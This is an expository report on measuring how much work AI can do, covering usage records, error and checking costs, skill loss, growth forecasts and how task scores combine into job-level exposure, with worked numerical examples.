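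Radiologists also score high, because interpreting images and writing reports take much of their time and have high success rates. But the classifier has no information about who the user is. Anthropic notes that people often use Claude.ai for personal health questions, so some of these conversations may come from patients who want their scans explained, which is much easier than making the diagnosis.

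Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. Allowing for failures lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using success rates from Claude.ai, and to 1.0 using those from the API. Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by AI's success rate on it, which assumes that a failed attempt saves no time. In practice a failed attempt can lose time, because the worker has spent time prompting, checking and sometimes repairing the damage.

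### What continued use says about reliability

If someone keeps using AI for a task, the results are probably worth the work of checking and correcting them. This is useful evidence, because people who do the work know better what checking involves than a rater reading a one-sentence task description. But the decision to keep using AI depends on the error rate (p), the detection rate (d), the checking cost (V) and the failure loss (L) together, and a usage record doesn't show them separately.

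Frequent use of AI doesn't mean that its output is accurate. For example, a copywriter might ask for 20 slogans, reject 19 in a minute and use the other one. A bookkeeper might have AI categorise payments, 99% of them correctly, and spend an hour a week looking for the mistakes. Both appear in the records as regular users, though the copywriter rejects 95% of the output and the bookkeeper corrects 1%.

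People may also keep using AI when it does more harm than good. They may not notice its errors, or the errors may harm someone other than the person saving time, as when an applicant loses a flat because of a mistake in an AI-drafted tenant reference.

Some records contain signs that users checked the AI's output. Requests for corrections are one sign, but follow-up questions may only refine the original request. Records from newer products contain fewer signs. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth when people wrote a blog post or article in its chat and Cowork products. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Claude Code users may check just as carefully after the session ends, but the records wouldn't include those checks.

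### Why low use is weak evidence of unreliability

People often don't use AI on tasks it could do well, for reasons unrelated to its error rate. Their employer may forbid it or not pay for it, or they may never have tried it. They may also use a different company's product, in which case one company's records won't include their use.

Surveys can reveal some of these reasons because they include people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked for each worker's occupation and listed its ten most important O\*NET activities. Workers then said which of these they performed and which they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use AI for it. The survey recruits from an online panel and weights the answers to match the workforce. It measures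 whether people use AI, but not how good the results are.

As in the Brookings review, clerical and administrative work had high exposure scores but low use. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills and face privacy or compliance rules. Occupations with low exposure scores but high adoption tended to give workers more autonomy. Existing exposure scores explained 7% to 44% of the variation in adoption across tasks, depending on the score.

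People doing the same task differ in whether they use AI. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. If a task's error rate were the main reason for using or avoiding AI, people doing the same task would behave more alike. Workers who did at least one high-adoption task were more likely to use AI for their other tasks, which suggests that habit and experience matter. Still, the same O\*NET activity can be low-risk in one workplace and high-risk in another, so reliability may explain some of the variation.

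Reliability probably explains more of the low adoption in caring and safety work, where Bick and colleagues think responsibility or liability may discourage use. An undetected error in these jobs can have very serious consequences, so workers may avoid even a system that rarely fails. Low use would then reflect how serious errors are more than how often they occur.

Access varies between firms as well. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs but only some tasks* reports on a government survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of US firms had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US workers about ten common O\*NET tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports some AI use on all ten, at widely varying rates.

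One company's records also miss work people do with another company's AI. Motorcycle mechanics have zero observed exposure in Anthropic's data, but TechInformed reports that Google matched Gemini conversations to car mechanics' work, including interpreting test results and troubleshooting electrical faults. The car mechanics' conversations involved images or other media more than twice as often as workplace conversations overall. Mouchel and colleagues point out that lawyers may use specialised legal services that don't appear in general chat records.

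Mouchel and colleagues therefore don't assume that AI can't do a task just because the task has no recorded use in Anthropic's data. When they fit their index to the data, they give full weight to tasks with recorded use, and they use their rating models to help judge which of the other tasks AI isn't applicable to.

### Platform users are not the workforce

Even perfect records of a platform would describe only its users. Yin and Ogut measure the difference with a simple ratio:

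ψ = occupation group's share of platform conversations / its share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Their ψ, the share of conversations divided by the share of employment, is therefore about 9 for consumer use and 15 for enterprise use. Food preparation occupations account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, so their ψ is about 0.08.

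Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression with ten exposure measures built from platform records, using census survey data on 13.1 million workers. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 under all ten measures, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Within Anthropic's composite measure, the estimates for consumer and enterprise use of Claude had opposite signs, although the enterprise estimates were not statistically significant.

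They then divided exposure scores by ψ, to approximate what the records would show if the platform's users matched the workforce. With Anthropic's measure, the estimated fall in employment per standard deviation of exposure shrank by 93%, from 0.139 percentage points to 0.010. With Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce, it shrank by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110.

The same adjustment weakened the link between observed exposure and the government's employment projections. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 0.70 points less projected growth before reweighting and 0.38 points less afterwards. Yin and Ogut also tried other measures in the same regression, and the results ranged from 1.50 points less growth with the Copilot measure to 1.74 points more with the ChatGPT measure. Workers' own reports of AI use, from the same survey programme that Bick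 and colleagues used, gave 1.67 points more.

The reweighting may overcorrect Anthropic's measure. Dividing by ψ assumes that a group with nine times its fair share of conversations has a score nine times too high. But in the published formula, uses beyond the first 100 raise a task's score only if they change the share that is automated. Reweighting also raises the scores of large occupations with few platform users. It put cashiers among the most exposed, although they do much of their work in person at a till.

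Yin and Ogut present the original and reweighted results as the two ends of a plausible range, which seems better than replacing the original results with the reweighted ones. They recommend that researchers report both and test whether their conclusions hold on data from other platforms. Reweighting can't correct the mix of tasks people use AI for within an occupation, because no survey representative of workers yet records how much time they spend using AI on each O\*NET task.

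## Putting a price on errors and checking

Treating the decision to use AI as a cost comparison separates four quantities that usage records combine: the error rate (p), the detection rate (d), the checking cost (V) and the failure loss (L). It also shows how AI can be worth using for one task but not for another that would save the same amount of time.

### The cost of delegating one task

Suppose it costs H to have a person do a task once, and that person lets errors through at a rate h. Each error does damage L, so the full cost of human work is H + hL. Giving the task to AI has four costs:

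- the price of running the AI, A
- the checking cost, V
- the cost of redoing by hand the errors that the checker catches, p × d × H
- the damage from the errors that the checker misses, p × (1 − d) × L

Delegating is cheaper if

A + V + p × d × H + p × (1 − d) × L < H + h × L

In this example, a person takes 60 minutes to write a client report, and their time costs $1 a minute. The AI costs $1 per report and gets 30% of reports wrong. A ten-minute check catches 90% of those errors, while a person working alone lets errors through in 2% of reports. The table shows the expected cost per report for two sizes of loss from a failure.

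| Cost per report | L = $500 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the AI | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Checking | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Redoing caught errors | $16.20 | $16.20 |
| Damage from missed errors | $15.00 | $150.00 |
| Total with AI | $42.20 | $177.20 |
| Total for a person alone | $70.00 | $160.00 |

Delegating is clearly worthwhile if a wrong report costs $500, but not if it costs $5,000. It saves $32.80 of work per report, but 3% of delegated reports go out wrong instead of 2%, which means one extra error per hundred reports. Delegating therefore breaks even when an error costs $3,280, the value of the work saved on a hundred reports.

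The worker spends 26.2 minutes per report in both cases, 10 on checking and 16.2 on redoing. That is less than half of the original 60 minutes, so the task counts as exposed in both cases under a rubric with a 50% time test. A strict reader of the equivalent-quality clause could reject the task because of the extra error, but would do so in both cases. Under either reading, the $500 report and the $5,000 report get the same rating.

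Skipping the check costs the employer 1 + 0.3L, which is cheaper than checking as long as an error does less than about $97 of damage. In general, a check saves money if p × d × (L − H) is greater than V.

The formula assumes that redone work is always correct. If redone reports contained unnoticed errors at the usual 2% rate, the break-even loss would fall from $3,280 to about $2,130. The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects a good report, and that the worker redoes rejected reports from scratch, though editing them might be quicker.

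Rearranging the comparison gives the highest error rate at which delegation still pays:

p = (H + hL − A − V) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

For the report, this is 57% when L is $500 and 27% when L is $5,000, so the required accuracy is 43% or 73%, respectively. However large the loss, the required accuracy never exceeds 80%, because at 80% the checked reports are as accurate as the person's own. An AI system can therefore be worth using even if it is far less accurate than the worker, provided that somebody competent checks its output. Measured success rates, like those from the tests described earlier, can be used for p, but the other quantities are harder to find.

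### What it costs to match a worker

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the cost of automating tasks with computer vision, AI that interprets images. They searched O\*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work has to be and what it would cost to collect example images, and got an average of nine answers per task. They then estimated the cost of building, retraining and running a system of that accuracy for five years, and compared it with what firms pay people to do the task.

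Automation was cheaper for 23% of vision tasks, measured by pay. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay in US non-farm businesses, so the tasks worth automating account for about 0.4% of that pay.

Svanberg and colleagues assume that the system is as accurate as the worker it replaces. In the notation above, p equals h and nobody checks, so the failure loss cancels and the comparison reduces to whether A is less than H. The 23% is therefore an estimate of how often a custom-built system is cheap enough, not of how often AI is reliable enough.

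Most of the cost is upfront. Svanberg and colleagues use a single case study to estimate engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years, at their 5% discount rate, these total about $2.9 million, so a firm would need to be spending roughly $630,000 a year on the task for automation to recover the engineering costs alone. In their example, a bakery's five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients, which costs about $14,000 a year. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

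The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about this cost. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rises to 49%. If one system could do a given task for the whole economy, the share would be 88%. Changing the required accuracy, the price of data or the engineering cost one at a time never raised it above 33%. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* reports that 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate and that 23%, measured by pay, are also cost-effective once the cost of customising the system is counted.

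A firm can rent one general language model and use it for hundreds of tasks, so the upfront cost per task is usually much smaller than for these systems. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language skills transfer between settings better than visual ones, but they expect that models will still need extra training for specialised knowledge, such as details of a firm's products. The 23% is probably too low for tasks that a general model can do without customisation, and it is little help in judging tasks where the obstacle is error.

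### Why the last points of accuracy cost most

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, by some of the same researchers, models each firm as choosing how accurate a vision system to build and leaving the rest of the work to people. To set the required accuracy, the researchers surveyed 3,778 people who knew the occupations and asked, "What is a typical error rate for employees currently doing this task?" The study's required accuracy is therefore the accuracy workers already achieve.

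That standard is convenient but debatable. The survey also asked for the worst error rate at which a worker would still count as qualified, and using that rate would have set a lower bar. The error rate an employer can tolerate from an AI system depends on who checks its work, too, as the report example shows. Respondents may also have only a vague idea of how often their coworkers make mistakes, a problem Svanberg and colleagues raise about their own survey.

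Standards also vary with the setting. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, found that 24.1% of 170 respondents called accurate output "extremely important" in AI tools for work, compared with 8.8% for personal use. These answers show that people see more at stake at work, but they can't be converted into an error rate, especially because the survey didn't define "accurate".

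To work out how much labour a system saves, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* measures how much uncertainty remains at each stage of a task:

share of labour saved = (U₀ − U₁) / (U₀ − U₂)

U₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, U₁ is what remains after the AI answers, and U₂ is what remains after a competent worker finishes. If uncertainty starts at 1.0 and a worker normally reduces it to 0.1, an AI that reduces it to 0.28 has removed 0.72 of the 0.9 the worker would remove, so it has done 80% of the work.

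Reducing the uncertainty further quickly gets expensive. The researchers trained vision models under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty. When a model chooses between two categories, the error from limited training shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps raised to the power 0.4. Halving that error takes about 5.7 times as many steps, and cutting it to a quarter takes 32 times as many.

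A small system for a two-category task saves 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size saves 91%. The computing needed for training rises with steps multiplied by model size, so the extra 11 percentage points require a hundred times as much computing. On a task with 500 categories, such as telling species apart, the same increase in scale raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

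A firm that minimises its costs will therefore often choose the cheap system and pay people to do the rest. For single firms, the study finds it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision work, with 8.4% from partial automation and 2.4% from full automation. If one system could serve a whole industry group, the total would be 96.7%.

The newer study's estimate is 11%, compared with 23% in the earlier study, even though the newer one allows partial automation. Much of the drop is probably because the newer study counts only the visual part of each task, includes the cost of a separate system for each judgement the task involves, and assumes six rounds of retraining a year where Svanberg and colleagues assumed one. Both results depend far more on how many users share a system than on how accurate it has to be.

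The labour-saving formula probably understates how much work checking takes. It assumes that human effort shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, which is reasonable for a radiologist whom the AI has given two likely diagnoses instead of twenty, but much less so for the bookkeeper, who has to look at all 200 invoices. The paper cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

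### How much checking is worth doing

In the report example, the check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors. In practice, people choose how carefully to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this with a detection function, which gives the chance of catching an error for a given amount of checking effort s. A common form is

d = 1 − e^(−αs)

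The parameter α measures how good the person is at finding errors. If the person spends no time checking, d is zero, and each further minute of checking raises it by less than the one before. Someone who catches 90% of errors in ten minutes has an α of about 0.23 per minute and would catch 99% in twenty.

With this function in the report example, the total cost is lowest with about 15 minutes of checking when an error costs $500 and about 25 minutes when it costs $5,000. Delegation then costs $38 and $49 per report, less than the person working alone costs in either case. But the worker spends 32 or 43 minutes per report, which is too long to pass the 50% time test. So when an error costs $5,000, the report counts as exposed with the hasty check, which makes delegation lose money, but not with the careful check, which makes it save money.

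The function optimistically assumes that enough effort will catch almost any error. A reviewer who doesn't know the relevant law will not spot a misapplied statute by rereading the page. If detection levelled off at 90%, the $5,000 report would again be a job for the person.

Huang and colleagues model workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They show that a tiny difference in checking ability can change which option is best. In the report example, with a ten-minute check and a $5,000 loss, it pays to delegate if the reviewer catches 92% of errors, but not if the reviewer catches 90%. An exposure score that averages over everyone in an occupation hides such differences between workers.

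Their model also separates the worker's interests from the institution's. Suppose an employee who values time at a dollar a minute bears only $50 of the $5,000 loss. Checked delegation then costs the employee $28.70, doing the report by hand costs $61, and delegating without a check costs $16. The employee therefore has good reason to skip the check, which leaves the firm with an expected cost of $1,501 per report. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can lower the value of some workers' output even if nobody is lazy or overconfident, and that a better AI system can make this worse by encouraging more delegation. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in a real workplace would depend on how much of the loss falls on the person who decides whether to check.

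*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same concern to the whole economy. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. Each cost can be high or low, which gives four kinds of work.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
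| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The report example supports part of their argument. Making the AI free would cut the $42.20 total by only a dollar. Reducing its error rate from 30% to 5% would bring the total down to $16.20, of which $10 is checking. As AI improves, checking becomes the largest cost, unless the employer decides that errors are rare enough to stop checking.

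Catalini and colleagues suggest that this is why people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where a firm keeps the savings from unchecked work and other people bear part of the damage. They argue that using one AI system to check another gives false confidence because the two tend to miss the same errors.

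The argument depends on checking costs falling more slowly than automation costs. That is plausible for legal advice or strategy, where the checker has to understand the problem, but less so for software with good automated tests.

### Whether people keep the skill to check

People learn to spot errors largely by doing the work themselves, so if AI takes over the work, the detection rate that an employer measures today may not last. Catalini and colleagues call one version of this the "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the entry-level tasks that would have trained future reviewers.

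Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study organisations that check work using both people and an automatic checker. A better automatic checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is running, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the most informative checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

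Nobody in this model makes a mistake. Letting the skill lapse lowers the expected cost, and the weakness appears only during an interruption. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but it can't protect decisions people make before it takes effect.

The best direct evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. An observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan describe, found that doctors doing colonoscopies without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI-assisted detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop fits a loss of skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Other studies link pilots' recent manual flying to better manual handling, but they don't show causation either.

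Some regulators already require practice. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. An employer could treat practice as another cost of delegation. If staff wrote one report in ten by hand, the average cost in the $500 case would rise from $42.20 to $44.98. That is a small price if the practice preserves the 90% detection rate. Studies that assume a fixed detection rate leave this cost out.

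### Stand-ins for the failure loss

The failure loss is the hardest quantity to measure, because serious errors are rare and firms seldom publish what they cost. Economists who want to include it usually need a proxy.

Besides "Consequence of Error", O\*NET rates how important it is to be exact or accurate in each occupation and how much responsibility workers have for other people's health and safety. The exactness rating is closer to a measure of how many errors are acceptable than of how much damage each one does. A data entry clerk may need to be very exact although most mistyped fields are cheap to correct. The responsibility rating comes closer to measuring the failure loss from physical harm, but it leaves out financial and legal damage. All three ratings describe whole occupations, not single tasks.

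Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, rated the risk of individual work activities rather than whole occupations. They had four language models score each of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities on two scales, from 0 to 3 for whether AI agents could do it alone and from 1 to 5 for how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed. On the risk scale, 1 means a minor inefficiency, 4 a severe risk of litigation and 5 injury or death. They averaged the four models' scores and rounded to a whole number. Activities with a risk of 4 can score at most 0.3 on their automation index, and those with a risk of 5 score 0.

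This brings the size of the loss into the index, but crudely. The allergist's prescription, which the 2023 rubric labels as exposed with added software, would score 0 if the models rated the activity 5, even if a doctor approved every prescription. In the cost comparison, a large loss rules out delegation only if checking leaves more errors than a person would make. The cut-offs also make the index sensitive to small disagreements between models. If one model changes its rating by one point, that can change the rounded average and cap the activity's score.

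Gao and Huang checked the risk ratings for 100 activities against the judgment of 31 experts. On the activities where the models disagreed most, the models' average rating was 2.51, while the average from experts in law, ethics and management was 2.86. Gao and Huang attribute the gap to the caution of people who would be held responsible, and they didn't raise the models' scores because the caps already penalise risk. The experts may instead know of consequences that a short activity description doesn't mention. In that case the models' ratings are too low, and some activities that should have been capped were not.

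### How a filter changes a growth forecast

These estimates feed into forecasts for the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting:

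productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks affected by multiplying the 19.9% that count as exposed on the 2023 rubric's scores by the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, which gives 4.6%. Dividing the 0.66% by this share implies an average saving of about 14% of a task's total cost. The percentage saving in labour cost is larger, because labour is only part of the total. MIT Sloan reports Acemoglu's corresponding GDP estimate as roughly 1% over the decade.

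The table keeps Acemoglu's other numbers and changes only the filter.

| Filter | Share worth automating | Share of economy affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19.9% | 2.9% |
| Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the whole economy | 88% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Svanberg and colleagues, minimal engineering | 49% | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Svanberg and colleagues, main estimate | 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% |
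| *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, single firms | 10.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The forecast varies almost tenfold depending on a number from research on image recognition. It was reasonable for Acemoglu to use the 23% figure in 2024, when few other estimates of profitable automation existed. But the figure mainly reflects the cost of building custom vision systems for single firms, and most of the exposed tasks involve language. It also assumes that the system performs as well as the worker, so it makes no allowance for AI errors, though a reader could easily think it did.

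The cost savings don't fill this gap either. Acemoglu took them from experiments that gave workers AI tools. Such experiments can measure the time people spend checking, but would rarely measure the damage from errors that surface months later. For the client report, an experiment that measured only time would record a saving of 56%, however much a missed error costs. Counting errors, the saving is 40% if a missed error costs $500, and there is no saving if it costs $5,000.

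Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. Harder tasks depend more on context and often have no objective outcome to learn from. Critics think the figure is too low. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the calculation leaves out some ways AI could raise output, and questions the estimates for those it includes.

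Others have kept the formula and updated the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and takes cost savings from more recent studies of firms that adopted it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which each year of progress in the leading models cut task time by 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity gain of about 175% on affected tasks and overall productivity growth of about 20% over the decade.

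Better models can't account for the whole difference between 0.66% and 20%. A 175% boost means a task takes about 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. Applying that saving to Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy would add about 3%. Even multiplying the 4.6% by 175% gives only 8%, so the 20% forecast must also be based on a much larger affected share of the economy.

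## From task scores to jobs

An occupation's exposure score is usually a weighted average of its task scores:

job score = Σ (task weight × task score)

The task weights add up to 1. Researchers choose them in several ways, and the choice alone can move a job across a cut-off. The average also treats tasks as independent, which is hard to defend when an AI error in one task carries over into the next.

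### Choosing the weights

Take an invented accounts clerk with five tasks.

| Task | Score | Share of time | O\*NET status | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter supplier invoices | 1 | 40% | Core | 4.0 |
| Answer suppliers' emails | 1 | 20% | Core | 3.5 |
| Match payments to bank statements | 0.5 | 20% | Core | 4.0 |
| Settle disputes with site managers in person | 0 | 10% | Core | 4.5 |
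| Sort and file paper records | 0 | 10% | Supplemental | 2.5 |

With equal weights, the clerk's exposure is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. Counting core tasks twice gives 0.56, and weighting by importance gives 0.51. Weighting by time gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A researcher who counts workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 would leave the clerk out under equal weights and include the clerk under the other three weightings.

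Equal weights assume that every task takes up the same share of the job, so the score depends on how finely O\*NET divides the work. If O\*NET listed the disputes as three tasks instead of one, the equal-weight score would drop to 0.36, even though the clerk would be doing the same work.

Eloundou and colleagues (2023) give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in most of their results. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) does the same, citing earlier work. But the 2023 paper uses equal weights in its chart of how many occupations pass each level of exposure, and in its estimate that 21.6% of occupations have exposure of at least one half. Double weighting is simple, but it gives a core task that takes an hour the same weight as one that fills half the week.

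Importance ratings have a similar weakness, because an important task can be quick. They also vary too little to change exposure scores much. A core task must average at least 3 out of 5, so no core task can count more than 1.67 times as much as another. This may be why Eloundou and colleagues found no significant change when they tried importance weights. They conceded, though, that ignoring importance produces some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

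Time shares fit the idea of exposure best, but O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so researchers have to estimate them.

- Mouchel and colleagues use shares that Bouquet and Sheffi derived from workers' answers about how relevant and how frequent each task is. Frequency is an imperfect guide, since a five-minute daily task comes up more often than a two-day monthly one.
- For observed exposure, Anthropic had Claude estimate the time.
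- *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) infers time from the order of tasks in job adverts, with each task counting for less than the one before. If each of the clerk's tasks counted 80% as much as the previous one, the score would be 0.63.

The clerk's time-weighted score of 0.7 means that AI could save at least 30% of the week, not that it would do 70% of the job. The 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed if AI can halve its time, and the two tasks scored 1 take up 60% of the week. Halving the time for the third task would save another 10% of the week if someone built the software it needs.

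### Why errors break the sum

Adding up task scores assumes that what happens in one task has no effect on the others. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks may have to come before others. They wrote that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how most work gets done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

Reliability is one reason the assumption fails. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only about 60% of ten-step tasks without error if nobody checks its work. An index that scored each step separately could reasonably rate all ten as exposed and give the job a score of 1, though about four in ten of the finished tasks would contain an error. To complete 90% of these tasks without error, AI would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

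An AI that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right about 60% of the time, assuming its errors are unrelated. If one misunderstanding of the request caused every error, the steps would succeed or fail together, and the work would be right 95% of the time.

Where people check also matters. If a worker checks every step, and catches and corrects nine errors in ten, about 95% of the finished work is right. A single check at the end with the same catch rate leaves about 96% right and takes one check instead of ten, but the worker has to send back the whole piece 36% of the time. An end check may also catch fewer errors, because some mistakes, like the one in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, don't show in the final result.

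### Handing over a run of steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton, Immorlica, Lucier and Shahidi model this trade-off between fewer checks and more failures. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The worker could give AI only the drafting and check the draft. Or AI could find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, a sequence the paper calls an AI chain, and the worker would still check only the report.

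In the model, a person takes a fixed time to do each step by hand. Giving a step to AI takes the worker some time to prompt and check, t, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the worker tries again, so the expected time is t / q. For a chain, the worker spends only the last step's t on each attempt, but every step has to succeed:

expected time for a chain = t of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

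The paper works through three steps, with times that we can read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompt and check once | AI success rate | Cheapest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest option for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes, even though AI fails at the second step 70% of the time. Doing the second step by hand would break the chain, and the worker would have to do the long first step by hand or check AI's work on it separately.

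The paper's main result generalises this example. However much better a person is than AI at a step, there are possible neighbouring steps that would make it cheapest for a firm to include that step in an AI chain. A task's own score is therefore not enough to predict whether a firm will automate it.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two types alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are consecutive, AI does both with one check and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An exposure index would give both orders the same score.

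Small improvements in reliability can therefore have sudden effects. In a two-step version, the firm uses no AI until AI succeeds at the easier step half the time. Between 50% and about 92%, the firm gives AI only that step, and above 92% it gives AI both.

The three-step example depends on the model's generous assumption that every retry has an independent chance of success. If AI fails at the same cases every time, retrying is useless. A worker who gave up after one failed attempt and did all three steps by hand would need about 33 minutes on average, hardly less than the 35.4.

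The model also assumes that the check catches every error. AI produces nearly three bad results for every good one, so if the worker misses one bad result in ten, about 22% of the accepted results will be wrong. If the worker gave AI only the third step, about 1% would be wrong. The 15.6 minutes leaves out the damage from accepted errors, which could easily outweigh the 20 minutes saved.

Finally, checking a chain takes the same time regardless of its length. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining is still worthwhile if each extra step adds some checking, as long as the added checking takes less time than doing the step separately.

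### What the evidence for chains shows

O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini arrange each occupation's tasks into a plausible order. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had documented in order. They then compared these sequences with the 2023 exposure labels and Anthropic's usage records.

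Tasks done by AI tend to cluster. Runs of consecutive AI-done tasks average 1.45 tasks in the O\*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the order. But an average of 1.45 means that most runs are a single task, so long chains are rare.

People are also more likely to use AI for a task if they use AI for the task next to it. The difference is 4 to 6 percentage points after allowing for the type of occupation or activity, which is sizeable when only 13% of tasks have recorded AI use. AI use two tasks away makes no clear difference.

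The evidence is weaker on whether scattered AI-suitable tasks hold back AI use across a job. An earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reported that they do. The October 2026 version finds no detectable effect in O\*NET occupations, though there could still be a modest one. It does find the effect in the business processes, where the order of tasks is better documented but the AI labels are less reliable because the researchers had to take them from the most similar O\*NET tasks.

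All these results are associations. Neighbouring tasks may simply resemble each other, and software that matches conversations to tasks could spread similar requests across both.

### Weak links

Chaining steps together makes it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. But according to the weak-links argument, a step that AI can't do, or does badly, limits what the firm gains from all the others.

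Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, formalise this for the whole economy. Output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Suppose five tasks count equally and AI raises the output of four of them tenfold, while the fifth stays the same. With σ at 0.3, total output rises to only 1.98 times its old level. Even unlimited output on those four tasks would raise it to only 1.99 times.

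They support a low σ with estimates, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, of how easily firms swap capital for labour. They argue that these estimates set an upper limit on σ. They also point out that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite huge growth in computing power. We would expect this if computing can't replace the tasks around it. But the evidence concerns whole industries, so it only indirectly supports weak links between the tasks of a single job.

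The O-ring model accounts for how well each task is done. The economist Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of every task, so one bad task can ruin the product. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps in a recipe.

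Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI and add that workers can spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among five tasks and AI takes over two. The worker now has 5/3 as much time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, the combined quality of those three tasks, multiplied together, rises by a factor of (5/3)³, or about 4.6. Total output improves as long as AI's work on each of its two tasks is more than about 46% as good as the worker's.

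That threshold is too lenient where quality means accuracy. A clerk who already gets 98% of entries right can't become 1.67 times as accurate with more time, so the extra time makes up for very little, and AI has to be nearly as accurate as the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

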